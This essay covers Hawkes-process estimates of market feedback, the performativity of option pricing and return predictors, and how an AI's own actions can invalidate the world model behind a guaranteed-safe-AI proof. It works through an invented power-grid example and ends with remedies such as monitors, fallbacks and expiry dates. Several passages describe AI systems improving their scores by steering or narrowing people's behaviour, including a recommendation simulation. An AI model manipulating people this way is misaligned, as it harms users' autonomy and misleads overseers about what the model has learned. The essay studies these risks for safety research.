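Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, then offered a simpler estimate. Count the price changes in many periods of equal length, and calculate

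n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If price changes are independent and arrive at a constant rate, the variance of the number of changes per period equals the mean, and n is zero. If the mean is 100 and the variance is 400, n is 0.5. In data from 2010, the estimate of n moved towards 1 as the periods got longer.

Such estimates can be wrong because news does not arrive at a constant rate. Suppose that no price change ever triggers another, but half the periods are quiet, with 50 changes on average, and half are busy, with 150. The mean is 100 and the variance is 100 + 50² = 2,600, so the formula gives an n of about 0.8 when the true value is zero. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) found the same problem with the full statistical method, which gave values near 1 for simulated data with no triggering. They concluded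 that the evidence could not support Hardiman and colleagues' claim.

Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, therefore let the rate of outside events vary. They found that the ratio was then usually far from 1, even over long periods, and that assuming a constant rate could inflate it by up to 0.3 when the data spanned several days. But if the rate of outside events can follow every slow change in activity, it may also absorb slow reactions that came from inside the market.

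Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, encountered this trade-off with eight American shares. The total ratio depended on how finely the background rate could vary, and standard statistical criteria selected different versions. Lee also found that when a share's price moves by one cent, the national price feed often records two half-cent moves less than a millisecond apart, because updates from different exchanges arrive at slightly different times. The model treats the second move as a reaction to the first. Without these false pairs, the triggering within one second fell by about two-thirds. This data fault cannot explain the earlier dispute, because the futures contract trades on a single exchange.

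An estimated ratio near 1 might also come from a market whose conditions vary widely. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a system where n was usually 0.65 but briefly rose to 1.35. Chain reactions grow while n is above 1, but they stay finite if the episode ends. The standard method, which assumes a constant n, typically gave 0.96, although the average over time was only 0.79. A market like this would be calm most of the time and briefly explosive, which is closer to Soros's picture than a market where n is always near 1.

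More data may not settle the question. In *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality*, Herrera-Marín (2026) shows that how much one can learn from the data about the gap between n and 1 depends on the number of events times (1 − n)². With a million events and an estimate of 0.999, that product is 1, which is too small to tell how large the gap is. The expected length of a chain reaction depends on this gap. Hardiman and Bouchaud say that their result holds only if a Hawkes process describes markets exactly, which they doubt.

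### A formula that changed option prices

The branching ratio does not identify which beliefs move prices. Sociologists have studied one such belief in detail, the formula that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published in 1973 for pricing options. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and Its Worlds*, writes that in 1970 the market for options and other derivatives was tiny, and many of the kinds traded in 2003 were illegal. By the end of 2002, outstanding derivatives contracts totalled $165.6 trillion.

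A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 tomorrow, and borrowing is free. An option to buy it tomorrow for $100 will pay $10 or nothing. A trader can get the same result by borrowing $45, adding $5 of her own and buying half a share. Tomorrow her half share will be worth $55 or $45, and after repaying the loan she will have $10 or nothing. The option should therefore cost $5, however likely the share is to rise. If it costs $7, she can sell it, use $5 of the proceeds and the $45 loan to buy the half share, and keep $2 without any risk.

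Black, Scholes and Merton extended this argument to prices that move continuously, with the trader constantly adjusting her holding. The only input to their formula that she cannot look up is the share's volatility, which measures how much its price typically moves.

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, divide the history of option prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange into three phases. When the exchange opened in 1973, prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders then began carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor, using them to buy options that looked cheap and sell ones that looked expensive. Borrowing and trading also became cheaper and easier, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumptions. By the mid-1980s the formula fitted market prices well.

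The third phase began with the crash of October 1987, which MacKenzie and Millo called a "collective trauma" (quoted in Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*). If the formula is right, all options on the same index that expire on the same day should imply the same volatility. Since the crash, options that protect against a large fall have implied a higher volatility than the others, because traders charge extra for the risk of another crash.

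MacKenzie calls the second phase "Barnesian" performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises MacKenzie's three categories. In generic performativity, people merely use a model; in effective performativity, the model changes what they do; and in Barnesian performativity, it makes the world more like the model.

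In 2011, the option traders Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb argued instead that traders had priced options competently for a century by comparing them with one another, and had never really relied on the formula. For example, if borrowing is free and a share costs $100, an option to buy it for $100 and an option to sell it for $100, both exercisable on the same date, must cost the same. Traders can enforce this rule without any theory of how share prices move. Haug and Taleb added that a trader who adjusts the volatility until the formula gives the market price is not using the formula to find the price.

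Historical evidence partly supports them. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh studied options and similar contracts traded in Johannesburg between 1908 and 1922, and concluded that investors already understood intuitively what determined the contracts' value. So a reasonable fit between the formula and market prices does not prove that the formula created those prices. But "never" seems too strong for Chicago, where traders paid for the sheets and used them. It is harder to say how much of the improvement there came from the formula and how much from cheaper trading, which would have helped correct mistaken prices under any sensible theory.

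### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

The theory behind the formula also led to portfolio insurance, a way for large funds to limit their losses without buying options. Suppose a share costs $100 and will rise or fall by $10 on each of the next two days. An investor with $105 wants to gain if the share rises but still end with at least $100. She buys half a share and keeps $55 in cash. If the price rises to $110, she has $110 and uses all of it to hold one whole share, which will be worth $120 or $100 the next day. If the price falls to $90, she has exactly $100, so she sells her half share and keeps the cash.

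The method works only if she can sell at $90. If so many others are selling that the price falls to $80 before she finds a buyer, she is left with $95. The theory assumes that her trades do not affect the price, which is reasonable for one investor but not when a large part of the market follows the same rule.

Sales of this kind can cause more sales. Suppose each 1% fall in prices leads insured funds to sell enough to lower prices by another 0.5%. The second fall leads to more sales, and the total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2%. A branching ratio of 0.5 gives the same sum.

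On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell by about 20%, and futures on the index fell by even more. A presidential task force found that portfolio insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, more than 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. It considered these sales an important cause of the crash. However, the economist Richard Roll noted that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20% that month, and that the American market fell less than most, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. His comparison shows that a crash could happen without portfolio insurance, but not how far American prices would have fallen without the insurers' sales.

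MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* applies its title to cases in which using a model creates "phenomena at odds with the model". If portfolio insurance deepened the 1987 crash, option pricing theory is an example, because its use helped cause selling so abrupt that, under the theory, it had almost no chance of happening.

### What happens to return predictors after publication

Investors also use academic research to choose shares. A return predictor is a characteristic, such as a low share price relative to a company's assets, that was associated with unusually high or low returns in past data. In 2016 the economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff published a study of 97 such predictors. For each one, they compared returns during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and the original study's publication, and after publication.

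Compared with returns in the original data, later returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it. A predictor that had earned an extra 10% a year would have earned an extra 7.4% before publication and 4.2% afterwards. The first drop may reflect luck, because researchers are more likely to publish predictors that happened to do well in their data. McLean and Pontiff treated 26% as the most that luck could explain, since some investors may have read early drafts. They attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors trading on the research, because luck cannot easily explain why returns fell further on publication. Returns also stayed higher among shares that were risky or expensive to trade, as one would expect if trading was eroding them.

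Later work has mostly changed the explanation for the decline. Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann estimated in 2020 that selective publication had inflated the original returns by only about 12%, which leaves more of the decline for trading to explain. But Tarun Chordia and others found in 2014 that the average return on well-known predictors roughly halved after American exchanges began quoting prices in cents in 2001, which made trading cheaper. Some of the decline might have happened without publication.

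Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller studied 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. If the original results had been luck, they should have faded in the other countries too. The finding also suggests that publication matters only where enough investors can act on it cheaply.

### When use makes a model truer

Trading on a model brings prices closer to its predictions when the trade that looks profitable reduces the model's error. A trader whose model values an option at $5 sells it at $7 and buys it at $3, and both trades move the price towards $5. This works even if $5 is somewhat wrong, as long as enough traders with enough money believe it. It stops working when they run out of money, or when people who disagree with them start to trade on a larger scale.

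Trading on a return predictor makes it less accurate. If research shows that cheap shares earn an extra 10% a year, investors buy them, their prices rise, and later buyers earn less. These trades also support the theory that prices already reflect all available information, but belief alone cannot make that theory completely true. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if everyone trusted prices to reflect all the information, nobody would pay to gather any, and prices would stop reflecting it.

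Portfolio insurance failed for another reason. Insured funds sold because prices had fallen, whatever they thought the shares were worth, and their selling pushed prices down further. Polakow and colleagues argue that finance researchers generally allow for feedback that limits itself, as when investors trade on a predictor until it stops working, but tend to overlook feedback that destabilises markets.

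The same trading strategy can correct prices in normal times and distort them in a crisis. In August 2007, several hedge funds that used similar statistical models to choose shares lost large sums within a few days, while the market as a whole moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one fund had probably needed cash and sold its holdings quickly. This lowered the prices of shares that the other funds also owned, and some of them had to sell as well. The funds' trades had normally helped to correct prices that were wrong according to their models, but the forced sales pushed those prices further from the models' values.

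## How an AI's actions can falsify the model it was verified against

An AI system with a mathematical proof of safety could still fail, because the proof relies on a model of how people behave and the system's own actions may change that behaviour. Something similar happened to the hedge funds that lost money in August 2007, whose models worked well until several funds with similar models had to sell at once.

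### What the guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model predicts what would happen after each possible output of the AI. A safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI against both and produces a guarantee, such as a proof that the AI always meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

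The world model has to cover every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than will really happen. Formally, it takes the current state of the world and the AI's action, and returns a set of probability distributions for what comes next. The AI's policy rule is not an input, so the model can represent people's reactions to the rule only if its description of the current state includes what they have learned so far.

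Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's plan as of May 2026, puts cybersecurity first and energy, transport and supply chains later. It also mentions epidemiology and macroeconomics, but suggests that verifiers in those fields may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

### A proof about a power grid

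An invented example shows how a correct proof can stop protecting people. A town's grid fails if demand exceeds 100 megawatts (MW), and evening demand is normally 80 MW. An AI sets the electricity price and can lower it in the evening to use up spare wind power. The grid's operator had previously made a few unannounced price cuts. Each time, about 5,000 of the town's 50,000 households noticed and switched on a washing machine or car charger that draws 2 kilowatts, adding 10 MW of demand.

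In the world model, evening demand is therefore 80 + 10a, where a is 1 if the AI cuts the price and 0 otherwise. The specification requires demand to stay at or below 100. Demand in the model never exceeds 90, so the verifier certifies the price cut.

The AI then cuts the price at seven o'clock every evening. For three weeks demand reaches 90 MW, as predicted. Then a local newspaper reports the pattern, and all 15,000 households that own a suitable appliance set timers for seven. The next evening they add 30 MW, demand reaches 110 MW, and the grid fails.

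The proof is still valid, but it shows only that demand stays within the limit if a price cut adds no more than 10 MW, and a price cut now adds 30 MW. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Here the prediction was accurate until the AI had acted on it for three weeks. Cancelling the next price cut at the last minute would not help, because the timers go off at the same time whether or not the price falls. The model predicts 80 MW for an evening without a price cut, but demand would again be 110 MW.

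According to *ARIA SAGEflex*, a research project on coordinating flexible electricity use with teams of AI agents, the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such methods.

### What went wrong

Several things went wrong in the example, and any of them could cause trouble without the others.

The operator had data on rare price cuts but none on nightly ones. A model can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when people have no new rule to learn. In one of Xu's tests of neural networks on artificial economies, the policy rule stayed the same but the random shocks were five times their usual size. Relative to the ordinary variation in the data, the most flexible networks' errors rose from less than 0.1 to between 3.3 and 3.8. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.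 The draft *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) also describes a world that is "increasingly out of historical sample".

The households also learned the AI's rule, so they could prepare for the twentieth nightly price cut but not for a surprise one, although the AI's action was the same. This is the Lucas critique applied to a machine's policy rule, and more data on surprise cuts would not have helped. Xu distinguishes between two parts of such a model. Some quantities depend only on the present state and action, as the temperature of a power line depends on the current flowing through it. A model that has learned this relationship can predict the line's temperature under any new pricing rule. Other quantities depend on what people expect, so modelers have to work out people's decisions again under the new rule.

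The grid also failed because everyone reacted to the same signal. If each of the 15,000 households had run its appliance for one hour at a random time during a four-hour window, about 3,750 appliances would have been on at once, adding only 7.5 MW. Instead, they all started at seven, and no household could have predicted the failure from its own electricity use. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) studies route predictions that cause traffic jams. It measures the share of drivers in a sample who changed their route because of the predictions, and uses it to estimate the share in the whole area. The grid operator could similarly have tried nightly price cuts on 1,000 households. If 300 of them had set timers, they would have added a harmless 0.6 MW, but the same share of the whole town would have added 30 MW. The trial would have had to last long enough for people to notice the pattern.

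The nightly rule may also have come about without anyone choosing it. Perhaps the operator intended one or two price cuts a month. But the AI made a new plan every afternoon, and its model always predicted that one more cut would use up spare wind power and raise demand to only 90. Like a government facing time inconsistency, it took people's expectations as given each time and ignored how its own choices were shaping them. A verifier that checks one evening at a time will miss this, so it has to check the whole series of decisions that daily re-planning produces.

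### A model that contains its own user

Households' behaviour depends on what they expect the AI to do, and the AI's behaviour depends on its model of the households. A complete model would therefore have to include the AI that uses it.

This can lead to a contradiction, where the model's prediction is wrong whatever it is. Suppose households understand the AI perfectly and set timers only if the price is going to fall, while the AI cuts the price only if its model predicts that demand will stay within the limit. If the model predicts that households will set timers, the AI leaves the price alone, and households, foreseeing this, don't set any. If it predicts that they won't, the AI cuts the price, which households also foresee, so they all set timers.

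Some randomness can restore a fixed point, as with the forecast of an outbreak that officials would prevent. If setting a timer is worthwhile only when the price falls on at least half of all evenings, the AI can cut the price on two evenings in five, chosen at random. Then nobody sets a timer, and a price cut adds 10 MW, as predicted.

The modeller can also avoid part of the problem by treating the AI's choice as an input. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) does this for an AI that answers questions about the world. The system treats releasing an answer as an action and predicts what would follow from each possible answer, so it does not need to know in advance which one it will give. Separate software then searches for an answer that would still be correct after its release. If there are several, the software chooses between them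 using criteria that people can inspect, and if there are none, it can choose the one that would be least wrong. This works well when people react only to the current answer. The households in the example react to what they expect tomorrow, so a model of them would still need some account of the AI's future choices.

That account need not be exact. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an observer can infer from an AI's past behaviour about its choices in changed conditions. Sometimes the observer can prove only that certain choices are worse than others by the AI's own standards, so a competent AI will not make them. That is enough for safety if it rules out all the dangerous choices. This approach would be harder to apply if several companies' AIs were setting prices in the same town, because each AI would have to allow for the others. Bengio and colleagues'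 guarantee covers only a single predictor.

### Drivers around autonomous cars

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a real-world example of the same problem. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in similar conditions. But the paper raises the possibility that other drivers will become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, in which case the estimate might no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example to show the limits of road testing, but a proof that assumed ordinary human driving would have the same weakness.

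Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings made by Waymo's autonomous cars on American roads to compare how closely human drivers cut in front of the Waymo cars and in front of other human drivers nearby. They found 706 cases of the first kind and 3,172 of the second. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the others. The difference remained when they compared only cars travelling at similar speeds. Because designers usually base a car's safety margins on how people drive around each other, the researchers recommend adding at least two metres to those margins.

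The result is good evidence that the two situations differ, but weaker evidence that drivers are becoming more aggressive. The study did not follow drivers over time, so it cannot show that they changed as they got used to the cars. Gaps under five metres were less common in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1% of cases compared with 14.4%. Drivers who cut in were also typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap was usually widening. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit a car that they know will give way, while others correctly judge that it brakes reliably and that a shorter gap is safe. The recordings do not show which explanation is right, but in both cases the car faces traffic that differs from what its designers measured. The recommended margin might change that traffic again, since a longer gap gives other drivers more room to cut in.

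Other research is similarly mixed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites studies in which people followed automated cars more closely or merged abruptly in front of them, but also a study that attributed such reactions to drivers' trust in the technology rather than to how the cars drove. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites one study in which people drove differently only when they could recognise the automated car, and another in which automated cars made traffic steadier and crashes less likely. An autonomous car can therefore make its designers' model of traffic wrong while making the road safer. That matters less than the failure of the grid, but nobody can still rely on the old proof to show that the road is safe.

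### Keeping the model right by changing people

An AI could also keep its model accurate by making people more predictable. Suppose the grid's AI offers discounts to households that let it control their appliances, until demand is exactly 85 MW every evening. The model is then almost perfect and the grid is safe, but people can no longer choose when to do their washing, which the specification does not cover. Verification may encourage such plans, because it is easier to prove how people will behave when they have few choices.

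An AI rewarded for accurate predictions has a reason to steer people in this way, as the video platform did. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines learning algorithms that change their own future inputs, as when a recommendation system changes its users' tastes or drives some of them away. In a simple simulation of content recommendation, some algorithms improved their performance by doing this. The incentive could stay hidden until the researchers changed the training method, for instance by adding meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. A modified method passed their tests. But a developer who did not know to test for the problem could easily mistake a score improved by changing users for better predictions.

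People may become more predictable even when the AI does nothing clever. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) let people take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more. Yet 41% took only the second box, compared with 26% of people who knew a random wheel had determined the contents.

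In a later experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and learned the result after each round. The "AI" calculated nothing and made the same prediction about a given person in every round, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. The increase came mainly from people for whom it always predicted both boxes. Whenever they took only the second box, they found it empty, which gave them a financial reason to start taking both. The experiment therefore does not show that people simply obeyed the prediction, but it does show that rising accuracy is poor evidence that a model has learned anything about people when its predictions also determine their payoffs.

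Bengio and colleagues propose to remove the incentive by training a predictor on a fixed set of data and never rewarding it for what happens after people use its answers. Developers could add later observations to the data for a new predictor, but they could not choose between two versions by comparing their accuracy in use. The proposal should make deliberate steering less likely, but a predictor could still change people's behaviour by accident, and its successor would then learn from the changed behaviour. The proposal also does not address harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, which is how the grid failed.

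### Whether acting always makes the model false

An AI can act on its model of society without falsifying it. Suppose the grid's model had allowed for any number of the 15,000 households with suitable appliances to respond at once. The verifier would have found that demand could reach 110 MW and would not have certified the price cut. If the AI had then offered the lower price to only 9,000 of them, demand could have reached at most 98 MW, and the verifier could have certified the offer. Even if all 9,000 set timers the next day, the model would still be correct because it already allowed for that.

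However, a model can allow for too many behaviours. If any of the 50,000 households might add 2 kilowatts at any time for any reason, demand could reach 180 MW, and the verifier could not certify the grid as safe even on an evening without a price cut. A useful model has to exclude some behaviour, and the proof protects the grid only if the model still includes the ways people actually respond.

Researchers can sometimes measure how people respond to an AI's actions. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to estimate how people speed up or slow down in response to an autonomous car. Their responses differed significantly depending on whether the car yielded, refused to yield or adapted to the driver. A model with a separate response for each type of car would stay accurate if a company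 switched types, provided people on real roads behaved as they did in the simulator. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a robot's world model must include how people change their movements in response to the robot's path.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, points out that physicists can define the limits of their theories fairly precisely. Newton's mechanics, for example, works at speeds far below that of light. Theories of society have much vaguer limits, so an engineer may not know when an AI's actions have put people in conditions where the theory behind its model no longer holds.

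*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests including this uncertainty in the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% per evening, the grid would have at least a 69% chance of lasting a year. But the operator cannot estimate ε from the first three weeks, when the model was right every evening, because the risk jumped as soon as people read the newspaper. The formula is correct only if ε also covers the evenings after people learn the pattern.

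Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. One is to include uncertainty in this way. Another is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair point, and it applies to the grid, where an auditor could have seen the 10 MW figure and asked where it came from. The third is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is less convincing for models of people, because an AI needs only one plan that works and can adjust it as people react, whereas a proof made in advance has to cover every reaction that matters.

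Even the cautious offer to 9,000 households assumes that each adds no more than 2 kilowatts. If electricity is cheap at seven every evening, some households may buy large batteries to store it, and each of those households could then draw several times as much. If the model's builders did not think of batteries, the verifier will not reveal the omission, because it checks only the behaviour that the model allows.

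## Keeping a safety guarantee valid when people respond

A proof that an AI is safe around people holds only while they behave in ways that the proof's model of them allows. Developers can widen the range of behaviour the model allows, predict how people will react, or change the AI's policy slowly. They can also look for signs that the model is wrong, or limit what the AI may do. Each remedy has a drawback, usually that it makes the AI less useful.

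### Allowing for more than people will do

A sound overapproximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using nondeterminism to model human behaviour. The model lists a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks the specification against each one. People can read and audit such a model, which might be impossible with one that predicted human behaviour accurately.

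Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, defends the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49.

In the power grid example, evening demand is normally 80 MW and the grid fails above 100. The operator's first model assumed that a full price cut adds 10 MW, but it adds 30 once 15,000 households have set timers. Suppose the modeller instead lets a full cut add anything up to 40 MW, and a smaller cut proportionally less. If a is the size of the cut as a share of the full one, demand can reach 80 + 40a. The verifier can therefore certify a cut only if a is at most a half. Other assumptions give other limits:

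| Most that a full cut can add in the model | Largest cut the verifier can certify | Demand if a full cut really adds 30 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Full | 110 MW |
| 30 MW | Two-thirds | 100 MW |
| 40 MW | Half | 95 MW |
| 100 MW (all 50,000 households) | One-fifth | 86 MW |

The half cut stays safe after the newspaper's report, but in the first three weeks it uses 5 MW of spare wind power instead of 10. Ammann accepts a similar loss in biology. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, even though this check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

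Even the 40 MW model could be wrong, because it assumes that smaller cuts produce smaller reactions. A household that has already set a timer may leave it on for a half cut. If all 15,000 do so, a half cut adds 30 MW and the grid fails. To allow for this, the model would have to assume that any cut, however small, could add 40 MW, and the verifier could then not certify any cut. The timers also run on evenings when the price stays the same, so the limit should depend on the largest cut people have come to expect rather than tonight's cut.

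### Predicting the reaction

The operator can certify a larger cut if she knows more about how households will react. Suppose she has good evidence that, once the news spreads, a cut of size a leads 15,000a households to set timers. Demand is then 80 + 30a, and she can certify a cut of two-thirds. This is the structural approach to the Lucas critique, and it fails if the evidence about households is wrong.

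The proof must cover every fixed point of the model and the path people take to reach one. Suppose the AI starts with the estimate of 10 MW, makes the largest cut that seems safe, and updates the estimate after people react. It begins with full cuts, demand reaches 110 MW, and the grid fails. It then raises its estimate to 30 MW and makes cuts of two-thirds, and demand is 100 MW. Further updates change nothing, so the AI has reached a safe fixed point, but only after causing a blackout.

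Engineers who design robots and self-driving cars have the same problem with conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a safety margin. If pedestrians stayed within a metre of their predicted paths in 90% of trials, a car that leaves an extra metre should have enough room about 90% of the time. But the extra metre changes how the car drives, and pedestrians may then walk differently.

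*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) adapts the theory of performative prediction to this problem. A robot measures its errors, sets a safety margin, moves with that margin and measures again, repeating until the margin stops changing. As with retraining, this process converges if reactions are weak enough. In simulations with two or three robots, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. But the guarantee holds only once the margin has stopped changing.

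*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that another method guarantees only a long-run average error rate. This does little to reassure a grid operator, since the average could be acceptable even if several blackouts occurred in the first month.

### Moving in small steps

To stay safe along the whole path, an AI can start from a very cautious policy and relax it gradually, leaving room each time for people's reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this for a car near a pedestrian. Let r be the current margin and q the distance from the predicted path that pedestrians stayed within in 90% of recent trials. If the car reduces its margin from r to r′, its route changes, and pedestrians may stray up to κ(r − r′) further. The new margin has to cover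 both distances:

r′ = q + κ(r − r′), so r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

If r is 2 metres, q is 0.5 metres and κ is 0.25, the new margin is 0.8 metres. The car has reduced its margin by 1.2 metres, so pedestrians may stray another 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3 metres, and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

In a simulated street, pedestrians stayed within the margin at the intended rate while the margin shrank. When the researchers used q alone as the margin, with no allowance for reactions, the share of runs in which pedestrians stayed within it fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. A second test, with drones, is less informative because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and none of the methods caused any.

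*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes the same approach, adding an allowance whenever the policy changes. The approach needs a starting policy known to be safe and an upper limit on how strongly people react. The simulation could not test whether real pedestrians have such a limit, because the researchers wrote the rule the simulated pedestrians followed.

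*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to lending. A bank starts with a threshold so strict that nobody gets a loan, then relaxes it in steps. Before each step, it adds up the loss it estimates at the new threshold from its latest data, a margin for sampling error, and an allowance for borrowers' reactions. Suppose the bank will accept a loss of 5%, it estimates a loss of 3%, and the sampling margin is 1%. That leaves 1 percentage point for reactions. If the bank allows half a percentage point for each 0.01 that the threshold moves, it can move the threshold by 0.02.

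Li and colleagues prove that the loss is very likely to stay within the limit at every step if the allowance is larger than borrowers' true sensitivity. They acknowledge that this sensitivity is typically unknown and suggest estimating it from knowledge of the field. A cautious estimate means smaller steps, and a bank may have to wait a year after each one to see who defaults. Starting with no loans is also awkward, because the bank learns nothing about who would repay.

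Small steps give little warning if people react abruptly. Suppose households find timers worthwhile only when the cut is at least seven-tenths of the full one. An operator who increases the cut by a tenth of the full amount each month sees demand of 86 MW at six-tenths, as the first model predicted. The next month, demand reaches 101 MW and the grid fails.

Both methods also assume that people have finished reacting before the next measurement, but the grid's households were still reacting after three weeks of price cuts.

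### Expiry dates, monitors and fallbacks

A guarantee can have an expiry date. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A short period is easier to verify and gives people less time to adapt. But weekly certificates would not have protected the grid if the operator had kept renewing them from the same model, because the fourth would have been wrong even though the first three were right. The operator would have needed new evidence before each renewal, such as a survey of how many households had bought timers.

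A run-time monitor checks whether events match the model's predictions while the AI is operating. If they don't, a simpler fallback controller takes over. Just switching the AI off may not be enough, because a self-driving car on a motorway would still have to stop safely.

Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, over a horizon as short as two steps, that the fallback could still return the system to safety. If the main AI is about to take the system to a state from which the fallback could not recover it, the fallback takes over first. The proof is much easier than proving that the main AI is always safe, but it requires a fallback that works. For the grid, this could be a contract with a factory that can switch off 10 MW of machinery within seconds, but not a return to the normal price, because the timers would go off anyway.

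The monitor's usefulness depends on how quickly people adapt. If 500 more households had set timers each day, evening demand would have risen by 1 MW a day from 90 MW, and an alarm set at 91 MW would have given the operator about ten days' warning. Instead, 10,000 more households set timers on the same day, so the first unusual reading coincided with the blackout.

Very slow adaptation can also escape notice. Suppose the weather typically moves demand by 3 MW from one evening to the next, while newly bought household batteries add another 0.05 MW each evening. After two months the batteries add 3 MW, which still looks like ordinary weather on any single evening. Averaging over many evenings would reveal the trend sooner, but by then hundreds of households might own batteries, and they would keep them even if the operator went back to the old price.

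Delay is most dangerous when harm grows before anyone can observe it. If infections double every five days and take fifteen days to appear in hospital figures, a monitor that relies on those figures will show a mistake only after infections have grown eightfold. A fallback can then slow the epidemic, but it cannot undo the deaths that have already happened. Similarly, houses built on a flood plain remain there after the government changes its policy.

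### Publishing the rule, or only giving advice

The operator could publish the AI's rule, for example a half cut every evening and never more. She would then know better what households expect, and they would react sooner, so she would learn more from a short trial.

Formal verification is well suited to making such a promise believable. A proof that a program can never offer more than a half cut concerns only the program, so it needs no model of households. Ammann argues that such proofs could help parties who do not trust each other to cooperate. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann would address this problem by combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

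A published rule leaves the operator less room to respond to surprises. It can also be easier to exploit, as when drivers cut in front of a car they know will give way.

Alternatively, the AI could make conditional forecasts and leave the decisions to people. Someone could then reject a bad plan, but the forecasts may still change behaviour once they are public. And if the operator follows every recommendation, households face the same prices as if the AI had set them.

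The restriction to giving advice may not last either. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that somebody can easily turn an AI that only gives advice into one that acts, by repeatedly asking it for the best action and sending each answer straight to a robot.

### Whether anyone can bound human behaviour

Most of these remedies need a limit on how strongly people can react, such as the 40 MW in the grid model or κ in the car's margin. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubts that anyone can justify such limits. In his talk he said a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one of the methods used, but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do.

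Replying to Ammann's article, he called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. He added that run-time monitoring was an excellent idea but would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. This last point seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is valid, and the monitor checks the model.

His main objection is harder to answer. As the table for the grid shows, a limit nobody could dispute lets the AI do very little, and a tighter one depends on claims about households that may be false. Engineers can sometimes enforce a limit physically. If a fuse stops each household from adding more than 2 kilowatts, the operator no longer has to worry about batteries. Nothing similar limits how many people will withdraw their savings or ignore a curfew.

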